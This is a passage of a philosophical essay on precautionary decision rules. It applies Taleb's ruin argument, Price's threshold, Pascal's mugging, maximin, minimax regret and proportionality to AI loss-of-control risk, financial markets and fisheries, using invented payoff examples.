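If *p* = 0.001, the chance of ruin is 0.1% after one exposure, 9.5% after a hundred, 63% after a thousand, and more than 99% after five thousand. People who accept the first gamble because the risk is small have the same reason to accept the second, and so on until they lose. The paper concludes that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

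Some decisions, though, happen only once. Humanity may hand AI research over to machines a single time, and a 0.1% risk taken once remains 0.1%. A defender of the argument can reply that other dangerous technologies will follow, so a general policy of accepting such risks still leads to ruin. This is a good reply if the risks stay the same size, but they might shrink. If the first exposure carries a 0.1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 0.2%, however many there are. AI developers might be in this position if they learned from each generation of systems how to control the next.

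The argument also applies to every constant risk, however small. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats a 0.001% risk of extinction per century as negligible, but that risk would add up to a 50% chance of extinction after about seven million years. A risk of 0.1% a year would reach 50% in about 700 years. Eventual ruin is therefore a poor reason to reject a risk unless the ruin would come soon enough to matter.

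Taleb and his co-authors' second argument concerns the size of the loss. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. If it lasts forever, the harm is infinite, and multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. On this view, destroying everything is much more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because people can recover from the smaller disaster.

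The assumption that ruin is infinitely harmful is hard to defend. A commenter on a blog post by the statistician Gelman (2015) argues that if all the good people could ever enjoy is finite, ruin prevents only a finite amount of it. Assuming infinite harm also makes expected-harm calculations useless for comparing options that each carry some risk of ruin. If building a technology carries a 1% risk of ruin and abandoning it carries a 2% risk, building is safer, but the expected harm is infinite either way.

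In *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a blog post for The NESS, the neurologist Steven Novella considers an experiment that could give the world cheap, clean fusion power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. He would go ahead. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the expected loss is less than a hundredth of one life. If the black hole would also prevent ten quadrillion future lives, the expected loss rises to about 10,000 lives, and the choice becomes much closer. Treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss therefore still gives people a strong reason for caution, and it lets them compare one danger with another.

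### Local and systemic harm

Taleb and his co-authors would apply their strict rule only when harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin. They distinguish local harm from systemic harm, which can spread everywhere, and risks with "thin tails" from risks with "fat tails". In a thin-tailed domain, no single case can dominate the total. Body weight is thin-tailed, because even the heaviest person adds little to the total weight of a large crowd. Wealth is fat-tailed, because one person can own more than the poorest two billion people together. The strict rule covers harm that is both systemic and fat-tailed, and ordinary risk management covers the rest.

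"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" classes small amounts of nuclear power as a local risk, because even a bad accident affects a limited area and engineers have studied such accidents closely. It classes genetically modified crops as a systemic risk, because they can breed with wild relatives and nobody can then separate the two.

Gelman doubts arguments about the burden of proof but agrees that risks that strike many people at once deserve different treatment. If each of eight billion people has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in an accident this year, about eight million will die and humanity will almost certainly survive. A single event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone has the same expected number of deaths, but it could also end human history.

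A permanent loss of control over AI would be systemic, because a system that had escaped control might spread worldwide and stop people from undoing the damage. Many other AI failures would be local or recoverable. Taleb's own warning about AI concerns failing software companies and disrupted markets, according to *Nassim Taleb Warns of Potential Market Crash and Bankruptcies* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

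Financial markets are harder to classify. Taleb and his co-authors use the 2008 crisis as an example of a fat-tailed shock that spread worldwide, so markets have both of the features that call for their strict rule. But the crisis was not ruin, because most economies recovered. They also warn that mistaking lesser harms for ruin can lead to overreaction, like dangerous surgery to remove a harmless growth. A financial failure would meet all their conditions only if it led to something like the permanent collapse that Manheim fears.

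The collapse of a single fishery is local, and natural barriers usually contain such disturbances. However, Taleb and his co-authors acknowledge that mass extinctions have happened when gas and dust travelled through the air and sea. Ecosystem failures in many regions at once would therefore be closer to the systemic group. Whether they could cause ruin depends on how many people could still feed themselves.

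This way of sorting risks has a serious gap. Taleb and his co-authors think analysts can tell whether a harm would be systemic by studying how a system is connected, without working out what would go wrong or how likely it is. In Manson's three-part structure, their harm condition is strict but their knowledge condition is very weak. The University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take?*, a page about the work of co-author Rupert Read, describes the principle as applying "no matter how small the risk". Critics reply that people would then have to act as if the Loch Ness monster existed. Taleb and his co-authors answer that the monster could harm only people at the lake. This leaves open what to do about an equally doubtful monster that could destroy the world. Hansson's symmetry tests could help exclude such cases.

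### When inaction can also lead to ruin

Supporters of genetically modified crops argue that the crops could prevent famine. Taleb and his co-authors compare this to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison is fair only if refusing to play means staying poor, with no risk of death. The NESS objects that the paper leaves out the risks of the alternatives, since farmers who give up modified crops may need more land, fertiliser and pesticide.

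Under the formula for repeated risks, taking a dangerous step can even lower the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that without advanced AI humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of ruin from causes such as engineered pandemics. Developing AI carries a single 2% risk of ruin, but if it goes well, it helps cut the yearly risk to 0.01%. Developing AI then raises the total risk over ten years from 1.0% to 2.1%, but lowers the total over a century from 9.5% to 3.0%.

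These figures do not show that companies should hurry. Waiting ten years would add about 0.9 percentage points of risk from the other causes, so the delay would be worthwhile if safety research in that time cut the 2% risk by more than 0.9 points. The ruin argument supports avoiding AI altogether only if AI would do little to reduce other risks of ruin, or if people cannot make it much safer first.

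Taleb and his co-authors also distrust many attempts to prevent ruin, because new interventions in a complex system can have side effects that create the danger they were meant to remove. They prefer to reduce the dangerous activity or add barriers that stop failures from spreading. For AI, this would favour building fewer risky systems over building a powerful AI to guard against the others. For banks, it would favour separating institutions, much as May made his model communities more stable by dividing their species into groups. For the sea, it would favour catching fewer fish over introducing a new species to repair the food web.

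### How long a loss must last

The ruin argument needs a clear definition of "irreversible". Neil Manson, reviewing Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, complains that Steel in effect uses the word for damage that takes a long time to repair, and asks how long is too long. He has the same worry about "catastrophe", which Steel applies to millions of people suffering severe harm but not to a carbon tax that costs a few per cent of world output.

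Scientists often leave "irreversible" undefined too. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 articles in which the idea played a substantial part and found that about three-quarters did not define it. Some researchers used "irreversible" in a categorical sense, for changes such as extinction that nothing can undo. Others used it relative to a period that matters to people. Two influential climate studies distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than 100 years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

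The extinction of a species is irreversible in the categorical sense. Hunters had wiped out Steller's sea cow by 1768, less than 30 years after European naturalists first described it, and no later conservation work could bring it back. But the rest of the world continued, so permanence alone cannot make a loss as bad as human extinction.

A lost decade of income is the opposite case, since a country can recover from it, although some of its people may not. But it can still leave the economy permanently smaller. If an economy that normally grows by 2% a year stands still for ten years and then returns to 2% growth, it stays about 18% smaller than it would have been. If harm is added up over all future time, this loss is infinite as well, though hardly anyone would call it ruin. Taleb and his co-authors can avoid that result by counting only complete destruction as ruin, and their paper does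 concentrate on such cases.

Whether the loss of a civilisation counts as irreversible depends on the time horizon. Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants in the second century and did not reach that number again until the 1930s. If a worldwide collapse took as long to repair, it would be irreversible by the political horizon but not by an ethical horizon of 10,000 years. Sixty generations would still have lived with the consequences, so a precautionary principle that ignored the collapse because people eventually rebuilt would be too lenient.

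Manson's question probably has no exact answer, but recovery time can be counted as part of the harm. A clearer distinction is whether anyone would be left to repair the damage. Survivors could rebuild after a crash, a famine or even the fall of a civilisation if they kept enough knowledge and resources, but extinction would leave no one to do so. Losing control to AI would belong in the same category as extinction only if the systems could indefinitely prevent people from regaining control, which would need separate evidence.

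Sunstein (2010), *Irreversibility*, distinguishes two useful ideas from the trivial sense in which every loss is irreversible because time does not run backwards. The first is that some losses are unique, so nothing can replace them, and the second is that keeping options open has value. Sunstein (2018), *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, turns the second idea into a rule to pay a premium to preserve the status quo while people gather more information. This rule is clear for a new technology, since a company that postpones an AI system can usually build it later. It becomes confusing for an overfished sea, because continuing to fish as usual preserves the status quo but may destroy the option of having a fishery.

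### Huw Price's low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price proposes that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. This principle doesn't rely on infinite harm or a strict line between reversible and irreversible losses. Price uses the example of the space shuttle before the *Challenger* disaster. NASA managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers estimated the real risk at about one in 100. The shuttle carried seven people, and a technology that could kill eight billion should have to meet a much stricter standard.

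Price takes a rough standard from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could end humanity.

This bound is lenient. Airlines run so many flights that even at this rate several aircraft crash every year, and the industry survives by investigating each crash and improving. Humanity could not learn from its own extinction in this way. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people is also an expected loss of 800 lives. AI also has no obvious unit of risk equivalent to a flight. A limit of 1 in 10 million per decade would be about ten times stricter than the same limit per year, while the same limit for each new system would be far looser than either if companies released thousands of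 systems a year.

Price infers that the two sides in a debate about catastrophe should bear unequal burdens of proof. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. Each institution guards against the worse mistake. If wrongly dismissing a warning about AI could kill everyone, people who dismiss it need much better evidence than those who want it taken seriously. Price applies this to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that described talk of existential risk as fearmongering. He argues that the editors lacked the expertise to be as certain as a dismissal would require.

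A 2019 opinion column in Daily Maverick argues the opposite, comparing Taleb's principle to imprisoning people on suspicion unless they can prove their innocence. But courts favour the accused because a wrongful conviction does grave harm, and the same reasoning favours precaution when a missed warning would do more harm than a needless restriction. The column is more persuasive against a ban than against an investigation, because studying an AI system costs its developer relatively little, while a ban could deprive patients of a cure. Price's principle concerns what people should take seriously, so it requires less than the rule in Taleb's paper, which forbids an action until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe.

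Price's principle applies beyond AI. He expects other technologies to create catastrophic risks too, and his reasoning does not depend on whether a system is new. The principle clearly covers nuclear arsenals, which have existed since the 1940s. It would also cover any stock market or ecosystem whose failure could plausibly lead to extinction.

If markets caused human extinction, they would probably do so indirectly. Suppose there is a 1% chance per century of a lasting worldwide breakdown of payments, a 1% chance that such a breakdown provokes a large nuclear war, and a 1% chance that the war ends humanity. The risk of extinction by this route is then one in a million per century, or about one in 100 million per year. Price's threshold of one in 10 million falls between these figures, so whether markets deserve attention as a cause of extinction depends on whether the risk is measured per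 century or per year. Price's principle supports the parity argument in that it applies the same threshold to every system. It does not imply equal effort for every system above the threshold, because a danger a thousand times more probable than another may well deserve more.

### Pascal's mugging

If the probability needed to justify action can fall without limit as the possible disaster grows, people can be made to act on absurd threats. Bostrom (2009) illustrates this in *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet in return for a magical reward. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days against the loss of one, so Pascal hands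 over the wallet.

The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. According to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger in his original version threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, which is closer to an argument for precaution. Neither version involves anything infinite, so Taleb's critics would still face the same problem if they replaced infinite harm with a very large finite harm.

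Fanaticism, the willingness to let tiny chances of enormous outcomes dominate decisions, is hard to avoid. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a devil who offers someone with one year left to live a 99.9% chance of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise. The devil then repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for cutting the chance of success by another 0.1%. Each trade looks excellent, but after some 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving. The formula for repeated ruin applies here too, except that the person accepts each small risk because the prize keeps growing.

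The person can refuse the final gamble only by rejecting some offer in the series, even though it adds hardly any risk and multiplies the reward, or by denying that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call views that stop somewhere in the series "timid" and views that accept the gamble "reckless". They apply both labels to harms as well. A reckless view of harm implies that a large enough imaginary disaster would justify any finite sacrifice, however improbable the disaster. Someone with a timid view would at some point ignore a vast increase in harm to avoid a tiny increase in probability.

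### Ignoring risks below a threshold

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* proposes that people treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Under this rule, Pascal could refuse a mugger who offers a tiny chance of an enormous reward in exchange for his wallet. The hardest part is choosing the threshold, which Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists among the main objections. That paper also distinguishes low chances in the world, such as the odds of a fair lottery, from low confidence in a theory. Claims about AI mostly involve low confidence in a theory, which can change after one good argument.

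*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) points out that a threshold also makes decisions depend on how people describe a danger. Suppose people ignore anything less likely than one in a million, and AI could cause extinction in 20 separate ways, each with a probability of one in 10 million. They would ignore all 20 if they listed them separately, but not if they considered them together as "extinction caused by AI", which has a probability of one in 500,000. Barrington adds that below the threshold, people become indifferent to how likely a loss is and how large it is. They would see no reason to spend the price of a coffee to make a one-in-two-million risk of extinction a thousand times smaller.

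A more careful version of the rule ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. Cibinel (2023) argues that any exact procedure of this kind either leads to fanatical choices again or makes preferences circular, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the threshold vary with the situation does not solve the problem.

Repetition is another difficulty, which the philosopher Pruss (2022) considers the biggest. Someone who ignores every risk below one in 10,000, and takes 10,000 risks just under that level, has about a 63% chance of disaster. A threshold should therefore apply to a whole policy, not to each decision. Pruss would keep improbable outcomes in the calculation but limit how much the most extreme ones can count. This stops the mugger from winning by naming a larger number. But it also means that an improbable extinction might count as no worse than a lesser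 disaster, and Pruss still has to say where the limit lies.

These problems matter little when a risk is clearly above any reasonable threshold. In the earlier example, the chance of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion was 2%. An American has roughly a 1% lifetime chance of dying in a road accident, and nobody considers wearing a seat belt a case of Pascal's mugging. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is anywhere near these figures, people can justify precaution without relying on astronomical stakes.

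Even if nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, as a sceptic may object, it does not follow that the chance is tiny. Pascal can put the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion using only the ordinary knowledge that strangers in alleys do not have magical powers. Putting the chance of an AI catastrophe below one in a million would require great confidence that automated research will stall or that people will keep control, and the evidence on AI feedback does not support such confidence.

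The objection has more force against some claims about what one person can achieve. Even if the risk is 2%, a single donor may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* illustrates this with a stranger in a pub who asks for a drink, arguing that buying it has a minute chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. EA Forum compares work on such risks to voting, which people do not usually regard as a mugging even though one vote rarely decides an election. The comparison is reasonable when many people's efforts add up. A government that regulates a whole industry can also change the risk far more than any donor.

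For markets and ecosystems, the objection is strongest against long chains of events that end in extinction, such as a payments failure that leads to nuclear war and then extinction. It does not apply to a depression, a regional famine or the loss of a major fishery, because such events have happened and are likely enough that the case for precaution does not depend on very large stakes.

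## What competing rules of precaution require

People need a rule for choosing how to respond to a danger that is probable or severe enough to deserve precaution. Philosophers and economists have proposed several. According to the parity argument, people should use the same one for AI, markets and fisheries. Critics argue that nobody could follow the simplest rule, which would be to regulate every possible danger.

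### The charge of paralysis

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) examines a strong version of the principle, under which governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. A risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility to count. Sunstein argues that this version gives no guidance, because inaction, strict regulation and every step in between all create risks, so the principle forbids them all.

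AI research, electronic trading and heavy fishing all carry risks, but so would abruptly stopping any of them. Applying the strong principle consistently would therefore rule out every option in all three cases.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. He attributes this to loss aversion, a belief that nature is benign, and a tendency to worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, such as air crashes rather than heat waves. People also picture a terrible outcome without asking how likely it is, and focus on one problem without noticing a regulation's effects elsewhere. He wants regulators to use "wide viewscreens" that take in all the effects of a decision.

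The parity argument is also a criticism of selective attention, but it concerns the neglect of other systems, whereas Sunstein's criticism is that people neglect the side effects of their own precautions. A person could study every drawback of an AI slowdown and still ignore other systems such as stock exchanges.

Defenders of precaution reply that few people hold such a strong version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall objects that Sunstein's charge rests on the assumptions that any risk, however small, triggers the principle and that action and inaction are usually about equally dangerous. Most formulations mention only serious harm. In many historical cases, including asbestos, delay did far more damage than regulation would have done.

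Steel defends precaution too, but considers several common replies to the charge that it contradicts itself inadequate. Some writers would ignore dangers below a fixed level of evidence, but the contradiction returns whenever the evidence for a precaution's side effects exceeds that level. Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger it addresses. On this view, antibiotics before surgery are a precaution against infection, and resistant bacteria are a separate matter. Steel sees no good reason to leave a plausible and serious side effect out of the decision. Steel also rejects the reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, because a government that imposes a regulation is also acting and may cause harm.

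Sunstein has no objection to weaker versions of the precautionary principle. He praises the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, which call for precautions that are proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and are consistent with earlier measures in similar cases. He also suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only research, stronger evidence telling the public, and still stronger evidence regulation. Scrutiny, like research, needs the least evidence on this scale, which helps the parity argument.

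### An example with invented payoffs

The remaining rules compare the possible results of each option in different ways. The invented payoffs below illustrate the differences. Higher numbers are better, and both cases use the same scale.

| Option | Hazard real | Hazard not real |
|---|---|---|
| AI: proceed fast | −1,000 | 100 |
| AI: slow down | −100 | 60 |
| Market: leave alone | −200 | 100 |
| Market: add circuit breakers | −80 | 95 |
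| Market: dismantle | −150 | −50 |

In the AI case, the hazard is that automated research leads to a loss of human control. Slowing down greatly reduces the damage but gives up 40 points of benefit if the hazard is not real. In the market case, the hazard is that trading programs turn a fall in prices into a much wider collapse. Circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall, give up only 5 points if the hazard is not real. Dismantling electronic trading is worse than adding circuit breakers whether or not the hazard is real.

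### Expected value

Under the rule of expected value, people multiply each payoff by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. If the AI hazard has probability *p*, the totals are

- proceed fast: 100 − 1,100*p*
- slow down: 60 − 160*p*.

Slowing AI is better if *p* is above 40/940, or about 4.3%. In the market case, leaving the market alone is worth 100 − 300*p* and adding circuit breakers is worth 95 − 175*p*. Circuit breakers are therefore better if *p* is above 4%. The thresholds are close because slowing AI prevents 7.5 times as much damage as circuit breakers do and gives up eight times as much benefit.

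Nobody needs an exact probability to use these thresholds. Someone who puts the AI hazard between 5% and 30% should slow down. But if their range is 1% to 10%, they can't use the rule to decide until they learn more.

The philosopher Greg Bognar would fill this gap by treating all the outcomes as equally likely. If each outcome has a probability of one half, slowing AI scores −20 and proceeding −450, while circuit breakers score 7.5 and leaving the market alone −50. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is an instance of what Hansson calls the "tuxedo fallacy", which is treating real uncertainty as if the odds were known, as they are in a casino. The equal probabilities also depend on how people describe the outcomes. Someone who listed two ways of losing control and one way of keeping it would put the probability of losing control at two in three.

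Expected value can also help people decide how much scrutiny a hazard deserves. Suppose each hazard has a 10% chance of being real, and an investigation could establish whether it is before anyone has to choose. People would then take the precaution only if they needed it. The expected result would rise from 44 to 80 in the AI case, a gain of 36, and from 77.5 to 82 in the market case, a gain of 4.5.

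Investigating the AI hazard is worth eight times as much as investigating the market hazard because it might spare people an expensive slowdown, whereas circuit breakers are cheap enough to add without knowing whether the hazard is real. The same rule can therefore justify unequal scrutiny, even if the hazards are equally likely. Real investigations are never this conclusive, though, and people would have to study markets anyway to design circuit breakers that work.

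### Maximin and Gardiner's four conditions

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. It requires a ranking of the outcomes but not their probabilities. In the example, it favours slowing AI, because the worst result is −100 rather than −1,000, and circuit breakers, because the worst result is −80 rather than −150 or −200.

As a general rule, maximin is too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if the second has only a 1% chance of yielding 5. In the market example, if circuit breakers were unavailable, maximin would recommend dismantling electronic trading to avoid a loss of 200, even though dismantling it would leave people 150 points worse off if the hazard were not real.

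The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he bases on the work of John Rawls:

- People cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or could make only extremely insecure estimates.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The possible outcomes are realistic.

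Gardiner thinks this rule matches ordinary decisions such as buying insurance. In his view, disagreements about precautions against climate change are really about whether the case meets the rule's conditions, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Supporters of rapid AI research expect new medicines and great wealth, and most people care about both. If faster research would bring forward by five years a treatment that saves a million lives a year, slowing down would lead to five million more deaths. The cautious option would not have guaranteed those patients an acceptable minimum.

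A defender of slowing AI can reply that it postpones the benefits without cancelling them. That reduces the loss, but the loss is still substantial. Jonathan Aldred's reading of Gardiner's condition helps the defender more, because it lets people disregard the gains if the worst outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. AI would probably meet this condition, since many people would say that no number of cures could make up for human extinction. But they would then have to give up even the largest benefits to avoid any realistic chance of extinction. Gardiner's condition was supposed to prevent maximin from requiring such sacrifices.

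Catriona McKinnon offers a moral reason to give the gains less weight. Writing about climate change, she compares spending money on precautions that prove unnecessary with leaving later generations a planet where they can barely survive. Following Rawls, she argues that making the worst-off people as well off as possible takes priority over increasing total benefits. If losing control to AI would leave future people far worse off than anyone would be after a slowdown, her argument supports slowing AI development. The argument is less clear-cut for AI than for climate change, because delaying AI could lead to deaths as well as financial losses.

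Steel takes Gardiner's rule to also require a precaution that is certain to prevent catastrophe with minimal sacrifice. A slowdown of AI research might meet neither condition. Even with a slowdown, a careless rival or gradual disempowerment could still end human control.

Circuit breakers meet the condition about gains more easily, because investors lose little from an occasional halt. Dismantling the market fails that condition. If a lasting worldwide breakdown of payments is a realistic possibility, that threat also meets the conditions about unknown probabilities and unacceptable outcomes, though it is doubtful whether halting share trading would prevent it. For ordinary market falls and well-studied fish stocks, past data provide rough probabilities, so people can use expected value instead. Someone who uses Gardiner's rule to justify slowing AI therefore can't easily dismiss market precautions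 that sacrifice little.

Steel's main objection to Gardiner's rule is that it applies only when the decision is easy. If a precaution has almost no downside and is sure to prevent catastrophe, most other rules will recommend it too. The rule is therefore little help with hard trade-offs, such as whether to delay medicines to reduce a risk of extinction.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two possible reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, where people who cannot assign precise probabilities decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, where people give more weight to worse scenarios. Ambiguity aversion supports more pessimism about AI than about an ordinary market crash, because market crashes have a long statistical record. It does not support more pessimism about AI than about an unprecedented financial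 collapse. Risk avoidance supports extra concern about AI only if AI's worst outcome is worse than a market's.

### Minimax regret

An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the AI hazard is real, proceeding fast has a regret of 900, because slowing down would have been 900 points better. If it is not, slowing down has a regret of 40. The rule therefore favours slowing down. In the market case, the largest regrets are 120 for leaving the market alone, 5 for circuit breakers and 150 for dismantling, so the rule favours circuit breakers.

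Maximin and minimax regret do not always recommend the same action. Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. The lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. Scientists disagree about whether the lake will survive only with the iron, recover without it, or die even with it. The results are as follows.

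| Option | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, people do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of adding the iron is −17. Under minimax regret, they add the iron, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson considers doing nothing the more precautionary choice because it avoids the worst outcome. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The lake example gives them some support, since maximin gives no weight to the chance of saving the lake.

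Minimax regret is also more protective of existing systems. If circuit breakers were unavailable, the largest regret would be 50 for leaving the market alone and 150 for dismantling it. People following minimax regret would therefore leave it alone, while those following maximin without Gardiner's conditions would dismantle it.

But minimax regret requires more information, because it involves subtracting the value of one outcome from that of another. Economists can estimate how much money a fishing fleet would lose from a smaller catch. There is no agreed figure for human extinction, so the 900 points of regret in the AI case are much harder to defend than the 5 points in the market case.

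Chisholm and Clarke recommend "dual purpose" policies, which do some good even if the feared harm never comes. Better security at AI companies, for example, might prevent ordinary theft as well as the escape of a dangerous system. Similarly, catching fewer fish can protect a food web and allow fish stocks to grow.

### Steel's proportionality

Proportionality requires a precaution to fit the plausibility and severity of the threat. Steel divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that supports it does not also count against it. If several precautions are consistent, efficiency favours the least costly. This is Steel's answer to the charge of paralysis, because a principle that forbids a dangerous activity may still permit a precaution with milder side effects.

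In the invented example, suppose an option counts as a serious threat if it could lose more than 120 points. Proceeding fast with AI and leaving the market alone are both serious threats. Dismantling the market could lose 150 points, so it fails the consistency test. Slowing AI and adding circuit breakers pass. If audits of AI companies also kept the possible loss below 120 points and cost less than a slowdown, efficiency would favour the audits.

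The same reasoning applies to fisheries. If the principle covers threats to people's food supply, then in places that depend on fish it can support catch limits that protect the stock without causing hunger, but it can't consistently support ending all fishing at once.

Randall also adjusts precautions to the evidence, but adds that a measure should need less evidence to justify it if it is likely to produce more evidence. Compulsory reports on how much AI research is automated, or on what trading programs are doing, would therefore need less justification than a ban.

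In *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, Munthe (2015), who has developed his own ethics of precaution, doubts that proportionality provides enough guidance. He points out that consistency and efficiency test particular measures but do not help people choose between versions of the principle. In the example, a limit of 90 points instead of 120 would rule out slowing AI, which could lose 100 points, but still allow circuit breakers. Steel proposes choosing a safety target first, and then the least demanding standard of evidence that people can apply consistently. Munthe replies that the target needs an ethical theory to justify it, and that Steel avoids giving one.

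Manson is more worried that Steel's approach counts harms two or three times. Steel wants precaution to influence how scientists assess a technology, which rule regulators use to judge it, and how governments choose between such rules. Manson's example is genetically modified crops. Scientists who take a precautionary approach are more likely to report that the crops may be harmful. A regulator then judges their report by a rule that the government has favoured because it is precautionary. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Manson says this process seems unfair.

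The market payoffs can illustrate Manson's worry. Suppose the best estimate of the hazard is 1%, which is below the 4% at which circuit breakers become worthwhile under expected value. If cautious scientists report 3% instead, the regulator should still leave the market alone. If the scientists report 1% but the regulator counts every loss three times, the threshold falls to about 1.4%, and the decision is the same. But if both happen, the reported 3% exceeds the new threshold, and the regulator adds circuit breakers.

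Adding a margin of safety at every stage can be reasonable if people openly decide to use a large total margin. It is a mistake if nobody notices that each stage has already added one. It would also be unfair to treat results for AI and markets as comparable if precaution was applied at every stage for AI but only once for markets.

Carter and Peterson argue in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* that matching precautions to threats is also difficult, partly because the strength of the evidence differs from the probability it supports. Someone might be certain that one activity has a 30% chance of wiping out a species of salmon, but have only weak grounds for thinking that another has an 80% chance of doing so. It is not obvious which activity deserves the stricter limits. Comparing a well-documented danger to a fishery with a more speculative claim about AI raises the same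 problem.

People also disagree about how severe a harm is. If severe harms require less evidence, an environmental regulator will demand little evidence that a building project threatens salmon, while the construction company will demand much more. Adopting the most worried person's view would make almost any harm count as severe. People are less likely to disagree about extinction, since nearly everyone would lose by it, but patients, AI companies and workers could reasonably disagree about how severe lesser harms from AI are.

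### The dispute over incoherence

Martin Peterson, the second of these writers, had already made a broader attack on the precautionary principle. He argued in 2006 that it cannot serve as a rule for choosing actions because it contradicts other reasonable requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, examines the stronger of Peterson's two proofs, which derives a contradiction from four conditions:

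- **Precaution:** if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other. The fatal outcomes must be equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- **Archimedean condition:** if a harmless outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some decrease in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance:** people do not prefer an act to another that is at least as good in every possible situation.
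- **Total order:** people can rank all the acts without going round in a circle.

Boyer-Kassem illustrates the Archimedean condition with a gamble that has a 25% chance of each of four outcomes, +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the gamble worse, but moving ten points from −10 to −5 exactly compensates, so the changed gamble is as good as the original. But if −10 stands for a fatal outcome, the changed gamble is less likely to be fatal, and someone who follows the precaution condition should prefer it.

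Boyer-Kassem rejects the Archimedean condition, which requires that exact compensation be possible. Many supporters of precaution already deny this because they think some outcomes are too terrible for ordinary benefits to offset, so it is unsurprising that their principle contradicts the condition. Aldred relies on the same view to defend Gardiner's rule.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that the precaution condition compares only the likeliest fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a team must repair a leaking nuclear plant, and each possible method could kill them. Suppose one method carries a single 10% risk of death, while another carries five separate risks of 4% each. Peterson's condition favours the second method, because 4% is less than 10%, although its total risk is 20%. If the team describes the five dangers as one, the condition favours the first method instead.

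Peterson's proof also requires a list of all possible outcomes. Some of the most important cases for precaution lack such a list, as chlorofluorocarbons once did, so the proof would not cover them even if it succeeded.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, tries to defend Peterson's conclusion by proving that similar contradictions arise even if people cannot compare every probability or every value. One of his examples of such uncertainty is whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay great improvements in millions of lives. He also doubts that the precautionary principle has any interesting application if people cannot specify even roughly what might happen.

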